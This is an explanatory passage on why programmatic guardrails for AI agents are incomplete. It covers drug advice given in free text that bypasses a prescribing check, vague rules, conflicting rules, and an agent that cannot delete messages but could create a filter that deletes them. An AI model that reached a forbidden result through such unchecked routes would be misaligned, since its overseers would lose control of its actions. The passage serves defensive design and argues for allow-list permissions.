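A program can check an order only if the model places one. If a patient asks in a chat what to take for a sore throat and the model writes "amoxicillin usually works well", the prescribing function never runs. The harness could scan replies for drug names, but it would miss "the capsules you had last winter" and might block "do not take amoxicillin". A second model could identify the drug from the text and pass its name to the check. *VeriGuard* (2025) uses a model in this way to fill in the inputs of a formally verified program. The program's decision is reliable only if the model interprets the text correctly.

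Some rules are too vague to write as a program. Baracaldo contrasts a list of forbidden words, which software can enforce exactly, with a ban on hateful speech, which needs a trained model to judge each case. Software can likewise enforce "Don't prescribe a drug from Doe's allergy list" exactly, but not "be cautious with frail patients". A developer can make part of a vague rule exact, for example by setting a maximum dose for patients over 80. The rest has to stay in the prompt, perhaps with another model to review the answers, and neither measure guarantees compliance.

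Rules can also conflict. In one of Baracaldo's examples, one rule forbids an agent to send emails and another requires it to alert an emergency contact if a user may be about to harm themselves. A program can't resolve this conflict unless somebody has decided in advance which rule takes priority.

The last gap is that these checks miss any action nobody thought to cover. A clinic may check calls to its prescribing function but not the emails the same agent can send to a pharmacy. Yue's agent might be unable to delete messages but still able to create a filter that deletes them automatically. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that fixed rules give consistent decisions but not necessarily correct or complete ones, and recommends testing the rules with scenarios written by other people.

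The safer default is to refuse every action that isn't on an approved list. An agent that can only read messages and draft suggestions can't empty an inbox, whatever happens to the instruction in its context. Those permissions would have been enough for Yue's original request, which was only to suggest what to delete.
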